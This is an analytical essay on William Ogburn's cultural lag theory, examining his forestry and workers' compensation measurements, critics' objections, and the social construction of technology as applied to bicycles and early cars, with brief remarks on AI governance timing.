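# Cultural Lag Theory and the Timing of Institutional Responses to Advanced AI

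## What cultural lag theory claims

Cultural lag is the interval between a change in material conditions and the change in customs, laws or institutions that adjusts to it. The American sociologist William F. Ogburn (1886–1959) set out the idea in 1922 to explain certain social problems that he traced to uneven rates of change. Typically, a new technology spreads, the rules that suited the old one stay in place for years, and people come to harm in the meantime. If Ogburn was right, laws and public bodies for artificial intelligence (AI) would arrive late, for reasons that have little to do with AI itself, and past delays might give some idea of how late.

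Ogburn set out the theory in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922), which he published while a professor at Columbia University. In *William Fielding Ogburn*, a 1959 appreciation in *Technology and Culture*, the sociologist Otis Dudley Duncan described him as insistent on statistics and verification but also impatient to find large explanatory principles. Ogburn also took the idea of lag into government, where he directed the research for a committee on social trends that President Hoover appointed in 1929 and later chaired a federal committee on the effects of new inventions.

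The economist Thorstein Veblen had already argued in 1899 that institutions fit past circumstances and never catch up with the present, though he did not use the phrase "cultural lag". *Teorie kulturní mezery* (Balon, 2017) calls his theory and Ogburn's essentially identical. *Cultural Lag* (Brinkman and Brinkman, 2006) reports that Ogburn denied taking the idea from Veblen, saying he had not read him on the point, and acknowledged a debt to Marx.

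### Ogburn's terms

Ogburn started from the observation that the parts of a culture depend on one another and do not all change at the same speed. In his opening example, a change in industry makes a change in education necessary. Industry is the independent variable and education the dependent one. If education changes later, the lag is the time between the two changes.

Ogburn then narrowed the comparison to material culture and adaptive culture. Material culture consists of physical things such as houses, factories, machines, raw materials, manufactured products and food. Adaptive culture is the part of non-material culture, such as laws, customs and institutions, that adjusts people to material conditions. Rules for handling equipment are wholly adaptive. Religion is adaptive only indirectly. The family is partly adaptive because some of its functions respond to material conditions, but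 others, such as affection, mostly do not.

Ogburn described the period between a change in material culture and the resulting change in adaptive culture as one of maladjustment. By this he meant that the old customs fit the new conditions less well than they fit the old ones, and less well than new customs will once they are adopted. He thought perfect fit and complete misfit were both rare. A maladjusted society can get along for decades, but not as well as it could with better-adapted customs.

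### The forestry example

Ogburn's first full illustration was the American forest. The early settlers were few and had plenty of wood but lacked farmland. They cleared trees together, and in some places killed and burned them and planted between the stumps. Ogburn called this policy exploitation and judged that it suited the conditions very well. Then the population grew, railroads and industry followed the Civil War, and loggers cut down the great forests around the Great Lakes. Soil washed away and the danger of floods increased. The policy nevertheless stayed the same until the first years of the twentieth century, when conservation took hold, which meant cutting less, cutting selectively and replanting.

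He drew two lines, one for the state of the forests and one for the policy on using them. The forest line changes from solid to dotted at point *a*, when plentiful forests become scarce. The policy line does the same at point *b*, when policy changes from exploitation to conservation. The lag is the space between *a* and *b*. Point *a* is the start date, when the need for a new institution arose, and point *b* is the end date, when an adequate one was in place.

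Both points were hard to date. Ogburn put *b* no earlier than 1904, when by his account the first National Conservation Congress met. Theodore Roosevelt's administration withdrew large areas of forest land from public entry around that time. Ogburn considered several dates for *a*. Some measures would have made sense early in the nineteenth century, but he settled on about 1875 as the time when the country should have begun large-scale conservation. The gap is 29 years, which he cautiously reported as a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

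The estimate could have been very different. Ogburn conceded that in 1922 many private owners were still exploiting their forests in the old way and that replanting was largely a matter of theory, so one could argue that *b* had not yet arrived. With an early start date and no end date, the lag would stretch to a century. Point *a* is also a judgment, made with hindsight, about when people ought to have acted. The two lines are also less separate than they look in the drawing. Loggers and settlers working under the policy of exploitation, rather than any invention, made the forests scarce, so the old policy helped produce the conditions it then failed to fit.

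### What Ogburn conceded

Ogburn wrote that his claim about material change coming first was not "in the form of a universal dictum", although the forestry case suggests a fixed sequence. People could conceivably work out an adaptation beforehand and apply it as the material change arrived, but that would take "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control". He also gave examples in which material change comes later. A religion may forbid certain foods or call for new kinds of building, and advances in science come before the machines that use them.

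Ogburn then set the exceptions aside and analyzed only cases in which the adaptive culture does not change first. Cases chosen this way cannot show that technology usually changes first, so he relied on general arguments for that claim. People adopted steam power for comfort, speed or wealth, not to suit a moral code or a form of government, yet it changed cities, the position of women and the causes of war. Material culture also accumulates, since inventors build on earlier inventions, whereas religion and the family do not obviously accumulate in the same way. He also cited the anthropologist Clark Wissler, who had found that Native American peoples tended to borrow one another's ways of getting food, shelter and transport before they borrowed ceremonies or social organization. Ogburn acknowledged that Wissler's rule had many exceptions. He concluded that most modern changes begin in material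 culture, which is a plausible inference, though he had not counted cases.

Ogburn later softened his position further. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) quotes a 1933 chapter in which he and his collaborator S. Colum Gilfillan wrote that sometimes the social invention comes first and sometimes the mechanical one does. By social inventions they meant things like patent laws, passports and chain stores.

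### The 1957 restatement

In a 1957 essay, "Cultural Lag as Theory", Ogburn gave a much broader definition, under which a lag occurs whenever one of two correlated parts of culture changes before the other, or changes more, and the two fit each other less well as a result. He wrote that the part that changes first "may be technological, economic, ideological, or anything else", so material culture no longer has a special place in the definition. One of his later examples was India in the early years of Buddhism, where, according to Briggle and Mitcham's encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, religion drove the changes in other parts of the culture.

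The broader definition is easier to defend but less informative. Suppose a country passes a law before a technology spreads, and the law shapes what engineers then build. Under the 1922 definition, this is an exception, and many such cases would be strong evidence against the theory. Under the 1957 definition, it is another lag, with the technology lagging behind the law. The sociologist C. Wright Mills similarly argued that technology lagged because entrenched interests controlled the patents. Brinkman and Brinkman list four conceivable types of lag between material and non-material culture, and almost any order of events will match one of them. Their earlier article, from 1997, quotes a critic's complaint that a theory built on such concepts fits "virtually any configuration". Osborne (2023), in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, goes further and judges the hypothesis impossible to measure,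 falsify or replicate.

That verdict is fairer to the 1957 version than to the 1922 one. In the 1922 version, technology changes first, a claim that historical evidence can contradict. The 1957 version requires only that the two parts be correlated and come to fit less well, and even this is hard to establish. Ogburn himself reported that an attempt to correlate social institutions with material cultures had found no very strong relationship. Hunting peoples, for example, practised both monogamy and polygamy.

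### Four separate claims

The 1922 theory contains four claims, and any of them could fail while the others held.

The order claim is that technology changes before institutions do. Given Ogburn's concessions, it can only describe what usually happens. A single early law therefore does not refute it, but a regular pattern of institutions shaping technologies from the beginning would.

The delay claim is that institutions follow after a measurable interval. Measuring it requires a start date and an end date, and the forestry example shows how much discretion there is in choosing both. Ogburn allowed that some lags might be too short to matter. Together, the order and delay claims make up the familiar story that technology changes first and law follows late, which the scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls the law-lag narrative.

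The misfit claim adds that during the interval the old institutions fit worse than they did before, and worse than those that replace them. If a legislature takes thirty years to pass a new law but the old law still worked well during that time, the delay was not a harmful lag. Ogburn admitted that judgments of fit were often "a matter of argument and opinion rather than a matter of fact", and he warned that a proposal for reform does not prove a lag, since the reform may be a bad one. Briggle and Mitcham worry that the word "lag" suggests the slower part of a culture ought to catch up, when people might reasonably choose to slow the faster part down.

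Finally, the cause claim holds that the delay comes from general features of institutions and societies and not from accidents of one case. Ogburn listed six such features:

- People may not yet have invented the institution they need. American city governments went on copying earlier town models for a long while.
- A known solution spreads slowly. In 1922 most state legislatures met only every two years.
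- One group feels the need, while the whole society has to make the change and another group may have to pay for it.
- Some institutions stand several steps away from the technology, as a city government does from a factory.
- An institution may be tied to something that has not changed. Ogburn thought women's position adjusted slowly to industry because it also depended on the family.
- People attach moral approval to existing arrangements, such as a constitution or monogamy.

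None of these causes depends on a particular machine. Ogburn looked for causes to find out whether lags were likely to be widespread, and of the theory's four claims, only the one about causes gives a reason to expect the same delay with a technology he never saw. Its weakness is that he did not say how much each of the six causes contributes, so a historian can use them to explain a delay of five years as easily as one of fifty.

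### Explaining a delay and predicting one

Ogburn knew roughly when forest conservation had begun, so he could look back and identify when it should have begun. In 1875, even people who foresaw the growth of population and industry did not grasp what it meant for the forests, and nobody could have known whether reform would come in 1885 or 1925. To predict the date, an observer would have needed a way to recognise the start of the lag at the time, a typical lag length for that kind of institution, and some reason to think that length would hold.

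Ogburn wrote that the length of a lag varies with the cultural material and that only analysis and measurement of each instance can establish it. He thought that if material culture went on changing faster and faster, lags would pile up, perhaps until people got rid of many of them at once in a revolution. But he said his analysis was not good enough for "definite prediction". Legal scholars now make a similar claim, called the pacing problem, that technology changes faster than law can.

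Ogburn and Gilfillan estimated in 1933 that the median interval between the origin of an invention and its readiness for commerce was 33 years. This figure could be mistaken for the typical length of a cultural lag, which the theory does not give, but it measures how long an invention takes to reach the market, not how long the law then takes to respond. Godin recounts that Ogburn argued in a 1937 federal report that the slow passage from first development to full use leaves time to study a technology and plan for it. On this view, a longer interval before full use would tend to shorten the legal delay that follows.

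The theory does support some modest predictions about the order in which institutions will adjust, though not about dates. Ogburn thought institutions close to a technology adjust sooner than distant ones, so he expected business trusts to develop quickly with changes in industry, and organizations of labor and capital to adjust before governments. Evidence could show such a prediction to be wrong. Brinkman and Brinkman say the theory can anticipate future problems, and predicting the order of adjustment is the most plausible way it could do so.

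### Institutional responses and advanced AI

Ogburn's adaptive culture includes beliefs and philosophies as well as laws, and nobody can put a date on a change of philosophy. An institutional response is something narrower that people make because of a technology. It may be a binding rule, such as a statute or regulation, or a court ruling, which can change what the law requires without new legislation. It may also be a specialised public body with its own staff and duties, or a voluntary standard or commitment that companies or professions adopt.

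The length of the forestry lag depends on which kind of response one counts and on whether one thinks it was adequate. Ogburn dated the end of the lag to the congress of 1904, which was a meeting and belongs to none of these kinds. The government's withdrawal of federal forest land was binding, but it did not apply to the private owners who went on cutting.

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and the agents built on them, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks over many steps. Models are not physical objects, so they fit a little awkwardly into Ogburn's material culture. They fit better with his wording from the 1930s, when he wrote that the "material and natural scientific part" of culture was growing faster than the rest. A harder difficulty is that these models are general. Workers' compensation, the law Ogburn chose for his one detailed measurement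 of a lag, addressed a single problem, accidents at work. A model that can write software, advise patients and produce political advertisements may create a different need in each field, and each need would have its own start date.

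## How Ogburn measured a lag, and what critics say about it

Ogburn used the forests as an illustration, but the only lag he tried to verify in full in *Social Change* (1922) was the delay in adopting workers' compensation, to which he devoted 24 pages. Under this system, a worker injured on the job receives a payment on a fixed scale, whoever was to blame, and usually gives up the right to sue the employer. Most American states adopted it between 1911 and 1920. Ogburn estimated that by then they had needed it for about half a century.

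### The old law and the new accidents

Ogburn laid out his procedure before he began. The investigator describes the old conditions and rules, then the new ones, and shows that the old rules do not fit the new conditions. Only after these steps, the investigator fixes the two dates and subtracts one from the other to get the length of the lag.

Before powered machinery, most Americans farmed or made things by hand, tools were simple, and accidents were few. Under the common law of negligence, a court looked for the person whose carelessness had caused the harm and made that person pay, as it would the owner of a vicious bull that gored a passer-by. Ogburn thought this law suited the conditions reasonably well.

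Machine industry increased work accidents. For 1917, a year of unusually heavy production, a federal statistician put the toll at 28,000 deaths, about 875,000 injuries that disabled a worker for four weeks or more, and 3 million shorter disabilities. Meanwhile, judges had given employers three defences against a lawsuit, and an employer who could establish any one of them paid nothing. "Assumption of risk" meant that workers accepted the ordinary dangers of a job by taking it. "Contributory negligence" meant that workers lost the case if their own carelessness had played any part in the accident, and the "fellow-servant rule" meant that they lost if a workmate had caused it.

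Ogburn judged the old law by what injured people received under it. In a New York study of 902 disabling accidents, 397 workers got nothing and another 304 got less than half of their lost wages and expenses. Between a quarter and a third of the families of married men killed at work in New York and Pennsylvania received no compensation. An Illinois commission found that only 53 percent of those who were paid had their money within two years, and legal costs took between a tenth and a half of an award. The new compensation laws paid almost automatically and gave employers a reason to prevent accidents. In a group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. Ogburn admitted that firms had other reasons to improve safety, that the new payments were too low, and that the laws in most cases covered perhaps 75 percent of employees at best.

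This is the most convincing part of the test, because the figures measure something definite and the difference is large. But they come from roughly the first decade of the twentieth century, when the supposed lag was nearly over. Ogburn showed that the old law was failing by 1905, but he had no similar figures for 1870, so he inferred that it had been failing for decades.

Another difficulty comes from dates that Ogburn reported, though he did not draw out what they imply. English judges first used the fellow-servant rule in 1837 and American judges in 1841, as industry was growing. The courts therefore responded to the new conditions fairly early, but in the employers' favour, so part of the misfit came from new law. Ogburn's theory blames old law that outlives the conditions it suited, and here only the underlying principle of fault fits that description.

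### Dating the need and the response

Ogburn found the end of the lag easy to date. No state had a general compensation law in force before 1910, apart from some narrow early experiments, and courts struck down the first attempts in Maryland, Montana and New York. Five states had laws in force by the start of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920. By the end of 1915 every highly industrial state except Pennsylvania and Delaware had one, so he chose 1915, give or take two or three years.

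The start date was harder, since nobody had counted industrial accidents in the middle of the nineteenth century. Ogburn worked backwards from later figures:

1. The census of 1870 recorded about 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade.
2. For 1913, a statistician had estimated 0.73 deaths per thousand employed men. Ogburn removed farm workers, soldiers, sailors and a miscellaneous group, and got about 1 per thousand.
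3. Applied to 1870, that rate gives 3,500 deaths.
4. In 1917 there had been about 30 long disabilities and 100 short ones for each death, which gives roughly 100,000 long disabilities and 350,000 short ones in 1870.

Ogburn concluded that 1870 was "hardly too soon" for compensation laws, even if the true accident rate had been half as high. At the same rates, the years from 1870 to 1910 produced 300,000 deaths and 9 million long disabilities among men in industry. He then dated the need for the laws to between 1850 and 1870, arguing that industry could have afforded to compensate workers from the beginning. Counting to 1915, the lag is 45 to 65 years, and he reported about half a century.

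The arithmetic is sound, but Ogburn assumed that work was as deadly in 1870 as in 1913. Fatal accidents in coal mining rose by about a fifth between the 1890s and the 1900s, while those on the railroads appear to have fallen. He knew his rate might be too high or too low. More importantly, he never said how many deaths make a law necessary. He used 1870 because comparable census figures for occupations begin then, a reason unrelated to when the need began. Manufacturing had nearly a million employees in 1850, and at his rate just under 1,000 of them would have died each year, but without a threshold we can't tell whether that was enough to make a law necessary.

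The measured lag depends on which dates are used, as the table below shows. Nine states passed the first lasting general laws in 1911, and Mississippi was the last of the 48 states to pass one, in 1948.

| Start date | Reason for choosing it | Lag to 1911 | Lag to 1915 | Lag to 1948 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1841 | First American use of the fellow-servant rule | 70 years | 74 years | 107 years |
| 1850 | Early end of Ogburn's range | 61 years | 65 years | 98 years |
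| 1870 | First comparable census of occupations | 41 years | 45 years | 78 years |
| 1884 | Germany has a working compensation law | 27 years | 31 years | 64 years |
| 1909 | The main American union federation backs compensation | 2 years | 6 years | 39 years |

All five start dates are defensible, but they mark different things. The 1870 date marks when harm became serious, 1884 when a remedy was available, and 1909 when the organised victims asked for it. Ogburn's half-century measures the lag only if one accepts his date for when harm became serious.

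### What other countries leave for technology to explain

Ogburn himself supplied the best evidence against a purely technological explanation of his result. Germany had a compensation law in 1884, and Austria followed within the decade. Norway, Finland, Great Britain, Denmark, Italy and France acted in the 1890s, and New Zealand, Greece, Russia, Bulgaria and Newfoundland had done so by 1910. The United States was the last of the larger Western nations to pass one. In 1906–1910 it had the highest rate of fatal accidents per head among 23 countries, nearly twice that of Germany or of England and Wales. Ogburn thought the missing laws were probably an important part of the reason.

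These countries used much the same engines, mines and railroads, yet passed their compensation laws decades apart. Britain industrialised well before Germany but passed its law 13 years after Germany did. Several countries that acted before any American state had far less industry than Pennsylvania. Technology explains why all these countries had injured factory workers, and so why compensation became an issue, but not the order in which they passed their laws.

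The German law also divides Ogburn's lag into two periods. For the first 14 to 34 years, depending on where in his range the lag starts, no country had a general compensation system, so Americans would have had to invent one. For the remaining 31 years, they could have copied Germany's. Ogburn said that a lack of invention did not cause the American delay, because the plan existed by 1884, but that is true only of the last 31 years.

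A defender could answer that, in the theory, technology creates the need for a response and features of the society determine how long it takes. This is a fair reading of the 1922 book, but it means the American figure mostly reflects American courts, states and parties. Using the figure for another country or technology requires knowing which of those features are shared.

### When the states acted

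The American states make a better test than the nations do, since they shared a legal tradition and left comparable records. In *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States* (2000), the economists Price Fishback and Shawn Kantor ask why state legislatures waited until the 1910s to pass workers' compensation laws when employers, workers and insurers all seem to have expected to gain from them.

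Fishback and Kantor's answer begins with the law of negligence, which changed quickly after 1900. The number of states that had limited employers' defences for accidents outside the railroads rose from 7 in 1900 to 23 in 1911. State supreme courts heard 154 such accident cases in 1900 and 490 in 1911. Premiums for accident and employers' liability insurance more than tripled after inflation. In Washington State, judges gradually took away the assumption-of-risk defence, and the insurance rate on a new plant with every safety device rose from 45 cents to $1.50 per $100 of payroll. Employers who had once had little to fear from lawsuits now faced higher and less predictable costs, so a fixed scale of payments began to look attractive. They could also recover part of the cost through lower wages. Among nonunion coal miners, Fishback and Kantor found, wages fell enough to offset all of the higher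 expected benefits.

Supporters of compensation also had to persuade the unions. The American Federation of Labor, the largest union federation, had wanted to abolish the employers' defences and keep the right to sue, and was wary of government regulation. It changed its position in 1909, once it saw that the reformed negligence laws still left many injured workers with nothing. The National Association of Manufacturers endorsed compensation in 1911. Employers and unions could not have set up compensation through private contracts, because American courts generally refused to enforce agreements in which workers gave up the right to sue before an accident happened.

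Fishback and Kantor then compared the states. They divided all 48 into early, middle and late adopters and averaged their characteristics around 1910.

| Characteristic | Before 1913 (14 states) | 1913–1916 (18 states) | After 1916 (16 states) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a law limiting employers' defences | 64% | 56% | 25% |
| Workforce in manufacturing | 35.6% | 24.1% | 16.4% |
| Manufacturing workers in plants of more than 500 | 29.5% | 22.1% | 17.9% |
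| Vote for Theodore Roosevelt's Progressive Party, 1912 | 28.7% | 25.4% | 19.8% |
| Index of accident risk in manufacturing | 1.35 | 1.76 | 1.98 |

Averages like these cannot separate one influence from another, since industrial states also tended to have more unions and more reformers. So the researchers also ran a hazard analysis, a method that doctors use to study survival. It estimates how each factor changed a state's chance of adoption in each year its legislature met, from 1909 until the state acted, with the other factors held constant. A law that limited employers' defences raised the chance by 7.9 percentage points a year. A law that restated the existing rules was not associated with earlier adoption. Union strength had the largest relative effect of any variable, and support for Roosevelt also mattered. Southern states were no later than others once the analysis allowed for their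 economies and politics, and having neighbours that had already acted did not lead a state to act sooner.

Accident risk had little effect, and in the simple averages the riskiest states acted last. This is less damaging to Ogburn than it appears, because his argument begins with the number of accidents, while the index measures only how dangerous a state's mix of factories was per worker, using Ohio insurance rates from 1923. It doesn't count how many factory workers there were. States with a larger share of their workforce in manufacturing did tend to adopt laws earlier, as he would have expected. Ogburn himself had noted that the six states without laws in 1922 were not very industrial.

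Their results change the account of what caused the laws more than the order of events. Industry did come first, but an earlier change in the law seems to have set the date. Legislatures and judges had weakened the employers' defences, which made the old system expensive for the people who had benefited from it. One part of the adaptive culture thus led another to change. Their statistical analysis starts in 1909, so it explains why Wisconsin acted before Georgia but cannot show whether anyone needed compensation laws in 1870. It does suggest why nobody powerful wanted them then.

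### Ogburn's six reasons in this case

With that record it is possible to check Ogburn's six general causes of delay against the one lag he measured.

His first cause, the scarcity of social invention, applies only up to 1884. His second, mechanical obstacles, played a small part. Waiting for the legislature to meet again might delay a state by a couple of years. But once employers and unions agreed, 42 states had compensation laws in force within about eleven years, even though legislatures met no more often than before. He compared such obstacles to a subway company's attempt to make passengers enter by the end doors and leave by the centre ones, which failed partly because so many people had to change a habit at once.

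Divided interests, the third cause, fit the evidence better. Ogburn thought the delay would have been shorter if everyone had been a worker liable to injury, and the strong effect of unions is consistent with that. But unions opposed compensation for years and large manufacturers helped pass it, so the division was not simply between workers and employers. In Missouri, lawyers who made their living from damage suits opposed it, and voters rejected proposals in 1920, 1922 and 1924 before approving a law in 1926.

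The evidence is mixed on the fourth cause, distance from the technology. Some firms ran relief funds for injured workers well before the state laws, which fits Ogburn's expectation that labour and capital would move ahead of governments. But the federal government gave its own employees compensation in 1908, a year before the union federation accepted the idea and three years before the manufacturers' association did.

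His last two causes were ties to other parts of the culture and the moral approval that attaches to existing arrangements. Both appear in court rulings. Judges voided private agreements under a general rule about contracts that served purposes well outside the factory. In 1911 a court struck down New York's compulsory law as a taking of property without due process, and the state had to amend its constitution before passing another in 1913. Still, this delayed New York by only three years, a small part of the half-century lag.

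All six of Ogburn's reasons have some support, but this is weak evidence for them because they are broad enough to find support almost anywhere. Fishback and Kantor could estimate how much a given law raised the chance of adoption, but Ogburn's list includes no such estimates.

In a review also titled *Social Change*, the social psychologist Floyd Allport (1924) made the related objection that culture does nothing by itself. He argued that people act and culture is the result, so a law of lag describes what happened without explaining it. He pointed out that Ogburn calls people the active agents in all social change on one page but writes on another that culture grows "because of purely cultural factors". Allport imagined a generation that inherited all its parents' machines and books but none of their skill. He thought its members would master some of the appliances by trial and error, and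 that one might then call the tools themselves a cause. But he considered the case unnatural, because each generation in fact teaches the next how to use what it leaves behind.

Allport mixed this point with confident claims about the inherited intelligence of different peoples, for which he offered little evidence, but the point does not depend on them. It applies directly to the accident case. Saying that the common law lagged explains nothing until someone identifies which judges, unions and employers preferred the old rules and what changed their minds. Allport still called Ogburn's treatment of lag brilliant and convincing, and suspected that Ogburn might accept a restatement in terms of people's habits. Ogburn later moved some way in this direction. According to *Innovation Without the Word*, from the mid-1940s he stressed that technology was one cause among several, that its effects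 were probable rather than certain, and that people had some freedom to choose.

### Four assumptions that critics dispute

Later critics challenged the test itself. Osborne thinks a lag study needs four assumptions that it cannot justify: cultural integration, normative progressivism, a measurable concept of lag, and unbiased selection. The main defence comes from the economists Richard and June Brinkman. Their 1997 article reviewed the case for and against cultural lag and discussed verification, and they returned to the theory in 2006.

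One objection to cultural lag is that the parts of a culture may not depend on each other. If a culture is a loose collection of things that happen to coexist, a change in machines creates no need for a change in law, and the law cannot lag behind. Brinkman and Brinkman reply with the holistic view of culture they take from Veblen, in which technology, government and business form one interrelated whole, but this asserts the disputed point more than it supports it. Ogburn was more careful. He thought some parts of a culture were closely connected and others more or less independent, and cited anthropologists who had traced what happened when the Chukchee of Siberia turned from hunting seals to breeding reindeer, and when the Plains Indians acquired horses. His accident study needs only the connection between factory injuries and the law on injuries, which nobody doubts. The objection is much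 stronger against his broader examples. He suggested that locally elected legislatures no longer suited a country with railroads and telephones, but conceded that political scientists did not seem certain what should replace them.

Ogburn's method assumes that an observer can recognise good fit without a value judgement, and critics are largely right to dispute this. Ogburn wrote that it was "not just" to make workers bear the whole cost of accidents and that it seemed fair for industry to carry part of it. A mill owner in 1880 might have said that the existing law suited industry very well. Ogburn also thought trade unions lagged because they organised by craft while capital had combined across whole industries. He said openly that he was judging this from labour's point of view, and an employer would hardly have called the weakness of unions a maladjustment.

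Historians have argued that this ambiguity helped the concept succeed. Robert Bannister's *Sociology and Scientism* recounts that by the 1930s other sociologists were questioning its usefulness for analysis and its claim to be value-free. Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, argues that it stayed popular into the 1950s because it combined social criticism with an image of objective measurement, which let social scientists take sides on public questions while appearing impartial. Its weaknesses became plain once they lost faith in progress as a general theory of history, though the concept revived briefly when atomic power arrived.

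Brinkman and Brinkman do not really contest this. They see the theory's ability to guide policy and point to possible solutions as a merit. In the later paper, they hold that the theory identifies problems without necessarily resolving them, and they look to Veblen's economics, which has its own theory of value, for solutions. Briggle and Mitcham, by contrast, treat the question of what should catch up with what as a series of value decisions that no technical finding can settle.

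The accident study holds up better against this criticism than most lag claims do. Once someone defines a good law as one that pays most injured workers promptly and loses little to legal costs, anyone can check how well each system meets that standard, even if they disagree with it. Also, if employers, unions and insurers had all come to prefer compensation by 1911, calling the old system a poor fit no longer means taking the workers' side. But that agreement came decades after the 1870s, the period Ogburn's claim was about.

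Measuring a lag in years assumes that its start and end can be dated. Ogburn admitted that changes are sometimes quite gradual, which leaves the ends of a lag somewhat indeterminate, but he insisted that the lag was no less real. That is reasonable, since a person can be bald without there being an exact moment when baldness began, but calculating a lag's length in years still requires specific dates. Ogburn also noticed that a real improvement in the rules makes the old ones appear to lag as soon as someone has thought of it. By that reasoning, 1884 is a more natural start date for the American lag than the 1870 date he used.

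In reply, Brinkman and Brinkman stress that Ogburn felt the need to prove his theory, had statistical training, and turned to the accident laws for that purpose. This answers critics who say he never tried. Anyone can reproduce the figure of 3,500 deaths from his census figures and ratios, but he gave no rule for choosing the years 1850 to 1870, so a different investigator might have picked others.

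Ogburn's illustrations cannot show how common lags are, because he already believed something was overdue in every one of them. He set aside cases in which the law changes first, and he did not look for technologies to which the old rules had adapted easily. Besides the accident laws, he offered six short illustrations, which he said he was listing "without an attempt at proof": the general property tax, the family, foreign relations, trade unions, legislatures, and the Hopi villages that stayed on top of their mesas for half a century after the danger of attack had passed. Some are quite persuasive. In Cincinnati, the taxed value of personal property fell from $67 million to $45 million between 1866 and 1892, while that of real estate more than doubled, because the tax could not reach stocks and bonds.

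The Brinkmans answer that either part of a culture may lag behind the other. This removes the bias towards cases where technology changes first, but it has the drawback already described.

Osborne goes too far in calling the hypothesis untestable, because some results of the accident study would have counted against Ogburn. If injured workers had been paid as well under the negligence law of 1905 as under the compensation laws of 1915, he would have been wrong that the older law was a poor fit for industrial conditions. If general compensation laws had come before the factories, he would have been wrong about which changed first. He had the figures to check both. But no result could have contradicted his finding about the length of the delay, because he had no fixed start date. He also did not test the causes of lag, which he listed after the measurement to argue that lags must be widespread.

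### What a fair test must fix in advance

Most of the trouble comes from choices Ogburn made when he could already see the result. An investigator could make these choices beforehand, and would have to write down at least the following.

- **The response and the place.** "The United States adopted workers' compensation" could refer to 1911, 1915 or 1948. The investigator should say whether the end date is the first state, the main industrial states or the last one.
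- **A rule for the start date that uses facts available at the time.** It might be the year in which deaths pass a stated number, or the year in which some country has a working law. Where two such rules disagree, as 1870 and 1884 do, both lags belong in the result.
- **A rule for the end date based on coverage.** New Hampshire passed a law in 1911 that left the choice to employers, and only 19 of them accepted it. By date of enactment New Hampshire was among the first states, but hardly any of its workers were better off.
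- **The standard of fit.** This could be the share of injured workers who receive payment, or the time they wait for it, with figures for the years before, during and after the supposed lag. The choice of standard will still be a value judgement, but readers can see it and reject it.
- **The list of cases.** The investigator should select technologies by a rule that ignores how the law responded, and keep the ones where law came first, where old law proved good enough, and where no response has come yet. The hazard analysis shows how to handle those last cases. A state that has not acted stays in the data as a state that has waited so many years, and nobody has to guess when it will act.
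- **The result that would count as failure.** For the order of events, it could be a law in force before the harm reaches the stated level. For the causes, it could be countries with the same machines and the same general obstacles whose delays differ by decades, as they did between Germany and the United States.

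## The automobile and the claim that technology comes first

Ogburn's best-known example of a lag is that of roads behind cars. Early cars were slow, and roads suited to horses served them well enough. Manufacturers then made cars faster while road builders kept to their old methods, so for years people drove fast cars on roads suited to slower ones. Briggle and Mitcham call this his classic description of a lag that technology causes.

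Ogburn treated the speed of cars as a fact to which everyone else had to adjust. Cars did become fast before engineers built highways for them, but in the first decades of the twentieth century Americans were still arguing about how fast a car should go, where it could go and who should get out of its way, and they passed many laws while they argued. If nobody had settled what a car was for when legislators began writing rules about it, it is hard to say whether the car or the rules came first. One school of sociologists and historians thinks most new technologies begin with their purpose unsettled in this way.

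### The bicycle and its riders

The sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker founded this school, which is called the social construction of technology. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), they borrowed a rule from the sociology of science that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs in the same way. Under this rule, a sociologist cannot explain why physicists came to believe in X-rays by saying that X-rays are real, because the same explanation would not work for N-rays, which a French physicist announced in 1903 and which do not exist. Similarly, a historian applying the rule to machines cannot explain a design's success by saying that it worked better, because people at the time often disagreed about what working meant.

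Pinch and Bijker's main example from technology was the bicycle. They began with its relevant social groups, each of which shares an understanding of what the object is. For the high-wheeled bicycle of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. The high-wheeler tended to throw its rider over the handlebars. Young sportsmen saw a "macho machine", while women and older men who wanted transport saw an unsafe one. Pinch and Bijker used the term interpretive flexibility to describe how the same object means different things to different groups, with each meaning leading designers to make different changes. Makers designing for the sportsmen fitted even larger wheels to make the bicycle faster.

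Closure is the point at which the disagreement ends and one design becomes dominant. Sometimes advertisers announce that a problem has gone away. At other times people accept a device as the answer to a different problem, as happened with the air-filled tyre. *The Social Construction*, a summary from the University of Missouri–St. Louis, recounts that Dunlop offered the tyre as a cure for vibration. Sports cyclists did not mind vibration, and most people thought the tyre ugly and impractical. The sceptics adopted it because it turned out to be fast. After 1898 people took it for granted that a bicycle had a diamond frame and air tyres.

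The tyre also shows a limit of the approach, which is better at explaining which problem people cared about than whether a device solved it. Cyclists decided that speed mattered more than comfort or looks, but whether the tyre was faster did not depend on their judgment.

Even so, it reverses Ogburn's scheme. Ogburn treated the machine as the independent variable and asked how long the rest of society took to respond. For Pinch and Bijker, the machine is what needs explaining, and society has no finished object to lag behind until closure.

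### Devil wagons and farm engines

Kline and Pinch (1996), in *Users as Agents of Technological Change*, applied the approach to the car in rural America, where rich city people first drove it in the early 1900s. Cars frightened horses, overturned buggies and killed chickens, and some farm women became afraid to drive their buggies. Country people called the car a "devil wagon". Farmers had built and maintained the local roads and regarded them as their own. Between 1902 and 1907, newspapers reported farm men stoning, whipping and shooting at motorists, and in 1909 farmers near Sacramento dug ditches across several roads and trapped thirteen cars.

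They also used the law. Counties in West Virginia and Pennsylvania banned cars, and Vermont required someone to walk ahead of each one with a red flag. A burst of laws around 1908 required drivers to slow down for horse-drawn vehicles and stop if a horse took fright. Legislatures also withheld support from road improvement schemes. Some roads were therefore bad because institutions had already responded to the car with hostility, whereas Ogburn saw bad roads as a sign that institutions had not yet caught up with it.

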